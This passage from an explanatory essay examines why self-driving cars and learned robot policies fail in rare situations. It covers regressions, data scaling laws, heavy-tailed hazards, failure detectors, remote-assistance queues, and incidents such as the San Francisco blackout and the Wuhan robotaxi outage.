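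If a system fails in a similar situation after a repair, that suggests the repair fixed only the original one. On 6 November, Waymo finished updating its cars to handle officers directing traffic at junctions. That day, one of its cars tried to pass the patrol vehicles on Interstate 280. In both situations the police were controlling traffic without a traffic light, but on the freeway they used moving cars. If that car already had the update, the repair didn't cover this situation.

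### How a new release can undo an old ability

A repair that works can stop working when the company changes something else, which engineers call a regression. By Waymo's account, the school bus failures of autumn 2025 were a regression. The feature for clearing the way had not changed, but it had been harmless until the new prediction method gave it different information. Regressions can happen wherever one part of the software depends on another, whether engineers wrote the parts by hand or trained them.

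Repairing learned software can also weaken abilities that the new training examples don't exercise, because training changes internal connections that the network uses for many abilities. Researchers call the severe form of this catastrophic forgetting. Engineers can reduce it by mixing old examples into the new training data, but they have to include enough of the rare ones.

An average score may not reveal the loss. Suppose a company tests each release on 100,000 recorded scenes, of which 100 involve a stopped school bus. If the new release handles 80 of these correctly and the old one handled 99, the overall score falls by only 0.019 percentage points. A tiny improvement in ordinary lane changes could offset that drop. The company would need a separate pass mark for school buses and for every other rare situation that matters.

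Regressions also weaken the safety evidence from earlier driving. Waymo's cars passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025, the month before the faulty release. Koopman argues that if the school bus failures were new that autumn, those miles came from different software and evidently did not predict how the new version would behave around school buses. The earlier miles still have some value as evidence, because most of a car's behaviour probably changes little between releases. But rare abilities need to be tested again with each release, and for long enough. Many of the cars that passed buses in Austin and Atlanta had stopped or slowed first, so a test that ended as soon as the car stopped could have missed the fault.

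## Estimating whether more data would close the gap

Waymo's cars failed at three kinds of freeway closure in seven months, but that history can't show how many more kinds there are. A better way to judge whether more data would help is to measure how fast the failure rate falls as training data grows, and extend the trend.

### Extending a curve

In many areas of machine learning, error falls roughly as a power of the amount of training data N:

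error = k × N^(−a)

The constant k sets the overall level of the error, and the exponent a sets how steeply the error falls. This law is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes, which makes it easy to extend, even beyond the range where it holds.

Cutting the error tenfold takes 10^(1/a) times as much data. The imaginary delivery robot whose failures halved with every tenfold increase in data had an exponent a of 0.3, so it would need about 2,150 times as much. With a = 0.7 the multiple is about 27, and with a = 0.1 it is ten billion. Whether collecting that much data is practical also depends on how much work the first batch took. A hundred people could record 2,150 afternoons of demonstrations in about a month, but no company can collect 2,150 times what its whole fleet drives in a year.

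The curve may also level off. Suppose a robot fails in 10 percent of attempts and a = 0.3. With ten times the data, it should fail in 5.0 percent. If one percentage point of the original 10 could never be trained away, it would fail in 5.5 percent instead, and engineers would need about 15,000 attempts to tell the difference. With a million times the original data, the failure rate would be 0.16 percent without this limit and 1.1 percent with it. A short stretch of the curve therefore can't establish or rule out a limit in principle.

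### What researchers have measured

In Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, the largest published study for driving, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 networks on recordings of human drivers, drawn from a collection of 447,000 hours. Each network received five seconds of traffic and predicted how up to eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. The prediction error fell roughly as a power law as computing power C increased. They found that to get the most from a given C, the network's size should grow as C^0.63 and the data as C^0.44. Ten times the computing power therefore calls for a network about 4.3 times larger and 2.8 times the data. These exponents describe how network size and data should grow with computing power, not how fast errors fall.

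The curve bent slightly, and a power law plus a constant fitted it much better than a power law alone. Baniodeh and colleagues could not tell whether the constant reflects real unpredictability in traffic or the study's limited data and simplified inputs. Even if prediction error cannot fall below some minimum, that would not set a minimum crash rate, because a driver can leave room for a cyclist whose next move nobody can predict.

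They also let the networks drive in 30-second simulated scenes, and the number of failed scenes fell with scale too. A scene counted as failed if the car caused a collision, or got much further or much less far along its route than the human driver had. This measures how well the car drives on average in scenes chosen to be interesting, not how often rare crashes happen. The researchers caution that their range of computing power was too narrow to establish a law for these failures.

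Lin and colleagues ran more than 15,000 trials on real robot arms for *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024). They collected demonstrations of pouring water and of placing a computer mouse on its pad in up to 32 environments, each with its own object. They tested each trained policy 40 times in new environments with new objects, and testers scored each step without knowing which policy they were watching. The gap to a perfect score shrank roughly as a power law in the number of environment-object pairs. A fit to the raw scores gives an exponent of about 0.58 for pouring and 0.68 for placing the mouse.

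Training in more varied environments and with more varied objects helped much more than adding demonstrations. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 800 to 6,400 across 16 environments did not raise the score on either task. Policies trained on 32 environment-object pairs for four tasks succeeded in 85 to 92.5 percent of attempts in new places. This is good evidence that a learned policy can generalise to new objects of a familiar kind, but 40 attempts are too few to reliably detect a failure that happens once in a thousand.

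The study also shows that extrapolation can be unreliable. Lin and colleagues predicted that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 pairs. But the last doubling, from 16 pairs to 32, cut the gap from 0.21 to 0.08, a much larger drop than the fitted line predicts. If that pace continued, about 140 pairs would be enough.

The exponent can also change with the difficulty of the task. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to put a peg in a hole. With 10 mm of clearance, the failure rate fell with an exponent of 0.72, so cutting it tenfold would take about 25 times as many demonstrations. With 4 mm, the exponent was 0.19, and the same improvement would take about 180,000 times as many. They found that, for a fixed success rate, log N grows in proportion to 1/(P − c), where N is the number of demonstrations, P is the clearance and c is a limit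 set by the whole system, 2.35 mm in this case. The number of demonstrations needed therefore rises steeply as P approaches c. Adding a wrist camera or improving the demonstrations lowered c, so what looks like a practical limit on learning may instead come from the sensors or the demonstrations.

Developers of large robot models also report steady gains. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026), success on 25 real-robot tasks kept rising as training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. Generalist AI reports a power law over more than 270,000 hours of data, although *Physical AI* notes that the result describes prediction error and comes from a company blog without peer review. According to the same survey, robot recordings are so similar that much of a large collection behaves like repeated data.

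The estimate also depends on the test conditions. In *Mind to Hand* (2025), a scaling law predicted the error closely, but policies trained without varied images did poorly when the test included changes in lighting and viewpoint. Error also may not follow an ordinary power law. *RoboJEPA* (2026) examines a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change in response to a robot's actions. In extrapolations to larger training runs, an ordinary power law was two to three times less accurate than one whose exponent changes with computing power.

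| Study | What increased | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baniodeh and colleagues | Computing power, with data and network size | Prediction error and failed simulated scenes | Power law plus a constant |
| Lin and colleagues | Environment-object pairs | Gap to a perfect score | a ≈ 0.58 to 0.68 |
| Xu and colleagues | Demonstrations | Failure rate in simulation | a = 0.06 to 0.72, depending on task and precision |
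| *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* | Hours of robot data | Success rate | Steady rise |
| *RoboJEPA* | Computing power | Error in predicting the scene | Power law with a changing exponent |

Everything in the table is an average over fairly ordinary attempts. None of these studies measured how quickly rare failures disappear.

### The heavy tail

Koopman, who reconstructed the Cruise crash, argues that good averages can mislead. He compares two imaginary worlds. In one, a car meets each of 100 types of hazard once per million miles. In the other, it meets each of 100,000 types once per billion miles. Both worlds average one hazard every 10,000 miles, so they look identical at first.

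The chance that a type with rate r has turned up at least once in n miles is 1 − e^(−rn). Suppose engineers perfectly fix every type the first time a car meets it. The results then diverge enormously:

| | 100 common types | 100,000 rare types |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards at the start | One per 10,000 miles | One per 10,000 miles |
| Types seen after ten million miles | 99.995% | 1% |
| New hazards after ten million miles | One per 220 million miles | One per 10,100 miles |
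| New hazards after a billion miles | Practically none | One per 27,000 miles |

In the second world, perfectly repairing every problem found in ten million miles would achieve almost nothing. The 5.6 million miles of recordings in Waymo's scaling study would include nearly all the common types but only about half a percent of the rare ones. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles would have included 24 percent of the rare ones.

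A company can estimate which world it is in. A method that the statistician I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's puts the chance that the next incident will be of a new type at about

(number of types seen exactly once) / (number of incidents so far)

After ten million miles, a fleet in either world would have had about 1,000 incidents. In the first world, each type would have appeared about ten times and almost none just once, so the estimate would be close to zero. In the second, about 990 of the incidents would each be the only one of its type, so the estimate would be 99 percent. The estimate also depends on how engineers sort incidents into types. Counting a chain, a gate and a utility pole as three types makes the tail look heavier than counting them all as thin barriers.

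The main weakness of this argument is that it treats each type of hazard as a separate lesson. A learned system may generalise from one type to another, as the arms in Lin and colleagues' study did with new objects. Suppose that fixing one rare hazard also fixed 99 similar ones. The 100,000 types would then behave like 1,000 groups, each appearing once per ten million miles. After 100 million miles, new hazards would appear only once per 220 million miles, as in the first world. Whether more data would close the gap therefore depends mainly on how far each repair generalises, and Waymo's experience with freeway closures is not encouraging.

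Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a related problem that affects even hazards developers know about. Dangerous events are so rare that most driving data carry almost no information about them. In Waymo's study, researchers cut their recordings into 541 million overlapping training examples, about nine for each 30-second recording. If nobody selected for it, an event that occurs once per million miles would appear in five or six recordings and therefore in about 50 examples, or one in ten million.

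If the network's error on those 50 examples is ten times its usual error, bringing it down to the usual level would lower the average by about one part in a million. Training that minimises average error therefore puts almost no weight on the event, and a scaling curve wouldn't show whether the network had learned to handle it. Among other remedies, Liu and Feng propose concentrating training on the informative events, but that works only for events somebody has recorded or thought of.

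Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving AI team, calls the slow climb in reliability a "march of nines". In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that each additional nine, from 90 percent to 99 and then to 99.9, takes about the same amount of work. He estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines during his roughly five years there. At that pace, four more nines would take seven to ten years.

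This is a recollection rather than a measurement, but it is much more optimistic than a power law in data. With a = 0.3, one more nine takes 2,150 times the data, and two more take 4.6 million times. The recollection and the power law can both be true if the work includes new sensors, training methods and simulators, because each can move a system onto a lower or steeper curve. If engineers run out of such improvements and can only collect more of the same data, progress could stop at a practical limit.

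### Ways round the tail

Developers can get more examples by training on other people's driving. Baniodeh and colleagues trained networks only on the movements of vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians around Waymo's cars, and found that ten observed miles were worth two to three miles of driving by Waymo's own staff. A car passes many other road users on every trip, so learning from them could multiply the available data. However, all the observations came from Waymo's cars, so the study didn't test how well recordings from other sources would work.

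Reasoning models offer another way to handle hazards that are missing from the driving data. Such a model, like Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, describes the scene and the likely consequences in words before it chooses a path. It builds on a network trained on text and images from the internet, which include many floods. It could therefore connect brown water over a road with a stalled engine even if its driving data contained no floods. If that works reliably, the number of miles driven matters much less.

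A driving model has to reason much faster than the robot model of Tang and colleagues, or start reasoning earlier. The robot model took more than four seconds to reason before each movement, and a car at 40 mph travels about 72 metres in four seconds. Extra computing at the moment of decision also has diminishing returns. When Baniodeh and colleagues had their networks generate up to 1,024 possible futures instead of eight, predictions improved, but beyond a certain point a larger network was a better use of the same computing power. A model may also explain a danger correctly and still choose the wrong path, so researchers can only tell whether the reasoning helps by testing how the model drives.

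A robot can also learn from its own experience. In reinforcement learning, it attempts a task many times, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. Like DAgger, this produces data from the situations the policy gets into, but it doesn't need an expert to correct each action. This method is most efficient while failures are common. A robot that fails once in ten attempts produces 100 failures in 1,000 attempts. One that fails once in 10,000 needs a million attempts to produce as many, which would take 100 robots about a week at a minute per attempt. That is practical for folding towels, but a company can't send its cars into floods to collect training data. Existing scaling laws don't help much in predicting the gains because, as *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out, they mostly describe training before deployment, not how a robot keeps learning in use.

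### Learning from failures

Most robot training data consists of successful demonstrations by people. *Failing Forward* (Zheng, Marri and colleagues, 2026) describes AFIL, a method that also trains on failures. The researchers had the model π0.5 attempt tasks in simulation and recorded what went wrong. A motion planner then computed how the robot could have recovered, and the researchers added these corrected attempts to the training data. They also trained a second action generator on the uncorrected failures. AFIL steers the robot away from the movements this second generator produces, and steers more strongly when the two generators' outputs differ.

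They tested the result on three unfamiliar simulated tasks, with 75 attempts at each:

| Task | Trained on successes only | Corrected failures added | Full AFIL method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting an unfamiliar cylinder | 15% | 53% | 63% |
| Stacking cubes among clutter | 16% | 41% | 48% |
| Sorting unfamiliar fruit | 11% | 55% | 64% |

Most of the improvement came from the corrected failures, which increased the number of successful examples from 1,500 to 2,500. For that much extra data of the same kind, even an exponent of 0.7 would predict an average success rate of only about 40 percent. The actual average was 50 percent, which suggests the kind of data mattered as well as the amount. The steering added seven to nine points per task, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance even with the three tasks combined.

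The evidence for steering is stronger on a real robot arm picking up a yellow cube, where the same trained network succeeded in 25 of 50 attempts without steering and 46 of 50 with it. These results support the view that the failures come from a gap in training, because a fairly modest amount of the right data removed many of them. They don't show that robots can reliably handle rare situations, since the full method still failed in 36 to 52 percent of attempts at the unfamiliar tasks, and a robot can record only the failures it has.

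World models could produce more training data from each recorded failure. In *FailureGen*, Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala (2026) took the movements from real failures, such as a robot dropping a reel of electronic parts, and inserted them into recordings of successful attempts. They used a world model from Nvidia, where they work, to generate video of what would happen. They then trained a failure detector on 75 of these clips and 66 real recordings. It caught 33 of 36 failures in a separate set of real recordings and raised no false alarms in 41 runs without failures. The best version trained on real data alone caught 28 failures and raised five false alarms.

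This is promising but preliminary, because five extra detections could be luck. Detecting a dropped reel is also easier than learning not to drop it. Because the method starts from recorded failures, it helps with known hazards that have few examples, but much less with kinds of hazard nobody has encountered.

A more basic question is whether the generated failures are realistic. In *Beyond the Happy Path*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five existing world models on robot interactions in a physics simulator, about half of which involved failures. They compared each model with a baseline that copies the first frame, predicting no motion. The best model's error in predicting the object's motion was only 10.4 percent lower than the baseline's, and two models did worse. The models tended to leave objects near their starting positions even when the robot had pushed or turned them. A driving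 simulator with the same bias might show a car passing through deep water unharmed, and a car trained in it could learn to keep going.

Zhao and colleagues then trained one of the models on interactions from a collection of 62,000 simulated attempts, many of them failures, with extra training on the areas where gripper and object touch. Its error in predicting object motion fell by 28 percent, and by 35 percent for objects it had not seen in this training. Another model predicted object motion less accurately after the training. They measured object motion only in the physics simulator. On videos of real failures, they measured how closely the whole predicted picture matched the recording. This match improved slightly, but a picture can match well overall and still show a dropped object landing in the wrong place.

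## What a system does when it cannot cope

Training data will never include every kind of hazard, so developers also plan for situations that their systems handle badly. They can keep the system out of such situations, have it detect that a situation is unfamiliar, make it slow down or stop, or let it ask a person for help. If these fallbacks always worked, a car could deal with a burst water main without understanding it, by detecting that something was wrong and waiting somewhere safe.

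### Keeping the system out

A company can restrict a car's operational design domain (ODD), as Waymo did with its flood restrictions, without giving the car any new ability. This removes the problem if the company knows where the bad conditions will be and gets its cars out first, which is hard even with a weather forecast. Waymo tracked the storm of 18 November 2026 in advance, reduced its fleet and paused its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Several cars still got stuck in flooded streets.

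Nobody can predict a fire or a police chase, so a company can avoid them only by ruling out far more driving than necessary. SFist's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended freeway service in the Bay Area and three other places because of work zones. Presumably many of the cancelled trips would not have passed through a work zone.

### Detecting that something is wrong

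Inside its permitted conditions, a system has to detect trouble for itself. Most failure detectors compute a score that should be low when things go well and high when they don't. Engineers have several ways to get one:

- Ensemble disagreement. They run several copies of a network, trained from different random starting values as in the test for underspecification, and measure how far the copies' answers differ. If five networks place a cup within 3 mm of each other on most days and 6 cm apart today, something has changed.
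- Inconsistent plans. A robot that plans 16 movements, carries out eight and then plans again has two plans for the same eight movements. If the first takes the arm left around a bottle and the second takes it right, the score jumps.
- Prediction error. The detector compares a world model's prediction of the next camera image with the real one. If the model predicts a cup in the gripper and the camera shows it on the floor, the error is large.

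Each of these signals misses some failures. If every network in the ensemble learned to find the cup from the bowl beside it, they will all miss by the same distance when someone moves the bowl, and their disagreement will stay low. The robot arm that closed on empty space where a bottle used to stand could have had consistent plans. Prediction error often reveals a mistake only after it has happened. It can also raise false alarms. Zhao and colleagues found a world model that tends to predict that objects will stay near their starting positions, and such a model will be wrong whenever the robot successfully moves something.

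The engineers then have to choose how high a score should trigger an alarm. Conformal prediction is a way to set this threshold from recorded runs. Suppose they record n successful runs, note the highest score in each and sort these values from lowest to highest. For a false alarm rate of α, the threshold is the k-th value, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 runs and α = 5 percent, k is 95. A new successful run is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 5 percent chance of landing above the 95th. A rate of 1 percent requires at least 99 recorded runs, and 0.1 percent requires at least 999.

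This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. It also assumes that the new run takes place under the same conditions as the recorded ones. In a house with different lighting, all the scores may rise, including those of runs that would have gone well. So the guarantee does not hold in unfamiliar conditions, where the detector matters most.

Recent tests on real robots are encouraging but small. The detector of Santhosh and colleagues caught most real failures and raised no false alarms in 41 other runs. By the rule of three, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 7 percent. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent would take about 300 runs without a false alarm. AFIL, the method of Zheng and colleagues, uses disagreement between its two action generators to adjust the robot's movements instead of raising an alarm. A mistaken warning then does little harm, because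 the arm corrects its path slightly and continues.

### Ten failures in ten thousand runs

False alarms matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a robot fails in 10 of 10,000 runs, and its detector catches 95 percent of failures and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of successful runs. It will catch nine or ten failures and raise about 100 false alarms. The same detector looks much better on a worse robot:

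| Failures in 10,000 runs | Failures caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,400 | 4,180 | 56 | 99% |
| 100 | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 10 | 9 or 10 | 100 | 9% |

The first row has the failure rate of Figure's robots in unfamiliar homes. As a robot improves, a smaller share of the detector's alarms are real, so a detector is easiest to use while the robot is unreliable. To keep half of the alarms real in the last row, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate tenfold without missing more failures.

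An alarm is worth acting on if the response does less harm than the failures it prevents. In the last row, the robot stops about 109 times to prevent nine or ten failures, so stopping is worthwhile if a failure does more than about 12 times as much harm as a stop. A household robot that pauses for ten seconds when it might drop a pan easily meets this condition, but a car that stops in a fast lane may not. A system that relies on detection has to recognise every edge case instead of handling it, which is easier but still leaves a long tail of rare cases that are hard to recognise.

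### When stopping is dangerous

Slowing down gives the software more time, but the Waymo car in San Antonio slowed and still entered the flood. A full stop seems safer, and on a quiet street almost any stop is good enough. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state that a car should reach when it can't continue its trip.

On a rainy Saturday morning in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car onto US 101 just south of the Golden Gate Bridge, according to Understanding AI's reconstruction from Waymo's crash report. Waymo was testing freeway driving but had not yet enabled it in all its cars, including this one. The car stopped in the right lane, about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles came off the ramp and got around it. After 2 minutes and 18 seconds, a Honda SUV tried to do the same and hit a pickup truck,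 which fell off the road. Two people in the truck complained of back pain and declined to go to hospital.

A driver who leaves a ramp at 45 mph and takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 30 metres before braking, and another 40 metres before stopping if the car slows at 5 m/s². Anyone who noticed the stopped Waymo only at the end of the ramp had to swerve.

The restriction on freeway driving helped cause this crash. Waymo had kept the car off freeways, so when the routing error put it on one, it had no approved way to drive to the next exit. Stopping was probably more dangerous than continuing slowly with the hazard lights on. The fault lies in the routing and in the rule for what the car does when it leaves its ODD. Something similar happened in Miami in March 2026. According to a rider's account cited by Understanding AI, construction brought a Waymo car to the edge of its service area, where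 it braked hard and stopped diagonally across a freeway on-ramp. It stayed there for 45 minutes until someone towed it.

Standing still can also be the wrong response to a collision. In Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo car. The car braked, but ran over his foot at 4 mph and stayed on it for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted it off. To stay put only when that helps, the software has to recognise where the injured person is, which the Cruise car could not do. A rule to always stay put, which looked like the obvious fix after the Cruise crash, would not supply that ability.

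### Asking a person

Remote assistance brings human judgement to situations the software may not have seen before, without putting a driver in every car. After the Santa Monica collision with the schoolgirl, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

The agent's answer can be wrong, as it was at the Austin school bus in January 2026. It can also come too late. A small staff can cover a large fleet if unusual situations arise at different times and places, but on 20 December 2025 hundreds of Waymo cars encountered the same situation at once.

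### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at a substation cut off power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as the law requires of human drivers. In some cases, though, it first sends a remote agent a request to confirm that the car can go, and the car waits at the junction for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution", according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

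Waymo (2026) gave the fullest timeline in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Traffic lights began to fail around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m. the company began to call some cars back because its depots had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests from the cars rose far above normal and answers slowed, which left some cars waiting at dark junctions.

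City officials give a different account. Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the emergency department, told a hearing on 2 March 2026 that problems with the cars began "almost immediately", The Voice of San Francisco reports. At 5:46 p.m. during the outage, the mayor texted Waymo's co-chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire truck heading to an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo suspended its service about nine minutes later. At 8:24 p.m. the executive told the mayor that all the locations he had reported were clear. Service resumed the next day.

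Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the blacked-out area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that counted as needing outside help, or nearly two per car. Waymo says that the car drove on by itself after more than 96 percent of these stops. SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car, which matches the remaining 4 percent. SFCTA seems to confuse stops with cars when it says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. It also reports that at least three cars hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters' way at two fires, including the one at the substation.

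The city called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who sponsored the hearing, contrasted this with the 30 seconds he said state law requires. Records that Fast Company obtained from the city's traffic centre show that its calls to Waymo about stalled cars had already averaged about 20 minutes since 2024 (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows*).

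Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, which Waymo says was not the case, there would have been fewer than one long stop for every four crossings. But the 7,000 crossings probably include some that an agent approved, so the figure doesn't show how many the cars could have made alone.

Philip Koopman told Fortune that it looked like an "operational management failure", not a software fault, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started. William Riggs, an engineering professor quoted by Mass Transit, argued that letting the cars go without the human check could have resolved the jams. Both explanations describe a design or operating fault. The case resembles the imaginary delivery robot that could cross a hose but had to wait for permission. Waymo has since added a way to mark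 a blacked-out region for its cars, so that they send fewer requests there, and an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. If the cars cross safely with fewer checks in the next big outage, that would confirm they already had the ability.

### Why the remote staff could not keep up

Waymo told the hearing that it has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, but it would not disclose the ratio of staff to cars. It is also unclear whether all 70 work at the same time.

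The company has 1,000 cars and 20 agents on duty. On an ordinary day, each car sends a request once every two hours, and each answer takes an agent one minute. That makes 8.3 requests a minute, so about eight agents are busy on average. If the requests are independent, more than 20 will be open at once for only about 14 seconds a day. The company seems to have more than twice as many agents as it needs.

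Then the lights go out in a district with 300 of the cars. Each of them reaches a dark signal every three minutes and sends a request at one signal in four, which is one request every 12 minutes. The whole fleet now sends about 31 requests a minute, and 20 agents can answer 20. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue stops growing once enough of them are standing still. That happens when the average wait, including the answer, is T minutes, where

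300 / (12 + T) + 700 / (120 + T) = 20

The solution is about 8.6 minutes, with 125 of the 300 cars stationary at any moment. If the junctions are so chaotic that each answer takes two minutes, the agents can give only ten answers a minute, and the wait grows nearly fivefold.

| Situation | Requests per minute before queues form | Answers possible per minute | Average wait | Cars stationary in the district |
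|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 8 | 20 | 1 minute | 2 or 3 of 300 |
| Blackout | 31 | 20 | 9 minutes | 125 of 300 |
| Blackout, slower answers | 31 | 10 | 41 minutes | 232 of 300 |
| Blackout, cars ask at one signal in 20 | 11 | 20 | 1 minute | 5 of 300 |

If each answer took a minute, about 45 agents could keep queues rare even in the blackout, but the company would be paying 25 of them to sit idle on all but a few days a year. If cars needed help at only one dark signal in 20, the existing staff would be enough. A more capable car, or a less cautious rule, would therefore be worth more in this case than doubling the workforce.

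Real queues are worse than the one in the example because, as the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, some robotaxis were blocking others. If an agent clears the second car in a line, it still cannot move until someone clears the first, so a company has to sort requests by location as well as by time. Smith was speculating about what had happened inside Waymo, but he says he has seen poor handling of such queues elsewhere in the industry.

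The one advantage of simultaneous requests is that they make a widespread problem easier to detect. A single car's request is weak evidence of trouble, like a single alarm from a failure detector. But in the hypothetical fleet, 31 requests in one minute would practically never happen by chance, so the company could know of a district-wide problem within a minute or two and pull its cars over before the junctions filled up. Waymo's new alert works on this principle.

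### Wuhan

Getting help was also part of the problem in Wuhan, China. At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, began to stop in the road. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that a suspected system failure triggered safety stops. The city had more than 1,000 of the cars, and a police officer said in a video cited by Reuters (2026) that at least 100 had stopped.

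During Baidu's robotaxi outage in Wuhan, one passenger sat for nearly two hours in the middle of an expressway with trucks passing on both sides. A video he provided shows his calls for help repeatedly being cut off, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. Another passenger read on his screen that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came and he got out by himself, AP reports. Police reported no injuries, although *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of other vehicles hitting stopped cars from behind.

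The cause was still under investigation the next day. Customer service staff blamed network trouble, according to EVMagz, but Baidu had not confirmed this. If they were right, the same fault stopped the cars and cut them off from help. A car that loses only its connection still has its sensors and driving software, so it should be able to reach the side of the road, and stopping in a live lane would be a design fault. However, the passenger's screen showed a malfunction of the driving system itself, and a car whose driving software has crashed may be able to do little more than brake. In either case, the stoppage is almost no evidence about what the cars had learned.

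Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Backup staff would have helped with the backlog in San Francisco, but they could not help if an earthquake took down the mobile network. Cars would also need to be able to get out of the way without remote advice.

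### What the need for help implies

In February 2026, US Senator Markey asked seven driverless-car companies about their remote staff. In a letter to NHTSA on 31 March, he reported that the companies refused to disclose how often these staff intervene (Markey, 2026). The companies also differed widely in where their remote staff work, what qualifications they need and how much connection delay is acceptable. Markey wrote that remote assistance is not inherently unsafe and may be an important backup, but that the secrecy "raises questions about their AVs' true level of autonomy". He asked the agency to investigate.

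The engineering standard for automated driving distinguishes Level 4, at which a car can reach a safe state by itself, from Level 3, at which it may depend on a person to take over. Smith argues that a car that parks out of the way, or keeps moving safely while it waits for advice, is at Level 4, but that one that pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs at Level 3. On this view, some of the cars in the blackout did not meet the definition of Level 4, though companies usually present them as Level 4 cars.

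The rate of help requests, which the companies withheld, would not be enough to show how capable the cars are. Suppose a fleet drives four million miles a week and sends a request every 100 miles, or 40,000 requests. If agents correctly overrule the car's planned action in 5 percent of them, the software alone would have made 2,000 wrong choices a week. At 0.1 percent, it would have made 40. Both fleets request help equally often, but the first lacks abilities that the second mostly has, and most of the second fleet's requests are unnecessary. To distinguish them, a regulator would need to know how often the agents' answers changed what the cars did.

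The same records could help to identify the reason for a failure. When an agent answers correctly from the car's camera images alone, the company can rule out the sensors as the limit, as in the remote-control test for robots. Companies would have to separate out cases where agents may also have used maps or phone calls. They could then retrain the software on the remaining requests, where people reliably succeed and the software would have chosen wrongly. Testing it on similar scenes in other cities would show whether the failures came from a gap in training or a more persistent limit.

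## The case for a fundamental limit and the case for an engineering problem

Several well-known researchers doubt that retraining of this kind will ever be enough, because they think something is missing from the way today's systems learn. Waymo, Tesla and the robotics company Physical Intelligence have built their businesses on the opposite view. Nearly everyone quoted on either side has money or a reputation at stake.

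### Outliers and uncertainty

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes*, an essay from before Waymo's recent expansion, blames the cars' problems on edge cases and adds that complicated domains tend to produce more of them. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Learned systems cope with a new situation only if it resembles situations in their training data.
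2. A domain as open as driving keeps producing situations that don't.
3. Learned systems will therefore keep failing on the road, and more data of the same kind won't stop them.

Marcus wants researchers to develop new methods for coping with "the endless array of edge cases".

The second premise is hard to dispute, because familiar things can combine in many ways. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* points out that any decent training set contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but that combining them can completely change what a car should do, as when a crossing guard holds the stop sign. A thousand familiar kinds of object and event can form about 166 million groups of three, which is more than any fleet will record.

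The two sides disagree about the first premise. A network that has learned how objects and actions combine doesn't need to see every combination. The robot experiments give each side some support. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, real robot arms usually coped with new objects in new places, but π0.5 usually failed when it had to combine familiar elements into a new task. If a policy did nearly as well on new combinations as on familiar ones, without any training on the new ones, that would be strong evidence against Marcus's view.

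In Colorado Politics' *What happens when robotaxis meet motorcades in DC?* (2026), Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, calls uncertainty the "kryptonite" of AI. She expects driverless cars to manage in normal conditions but to freeze among Washington's motorcades, protests and road closures.

She explained her reasons further in a late 2024 podcast interview with Ian Krietzberg. People take in a whole scene and almost immediately understand what to do, while a car's perception software often gets the scene wrong. Her example is a man juggling in the middle of a San Francisco junction. Developers could train a network to recognise him with perhaps a million images of jugglers. But if he juggled flashing balls, the software might fail again, because computer vision handles rotating and flashing lights poorly and researchers have "no idea how to stop that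 problem". She concludes that, without a fundamental breakthrough, companies will never eliminate such errors using neural networks as they do now.

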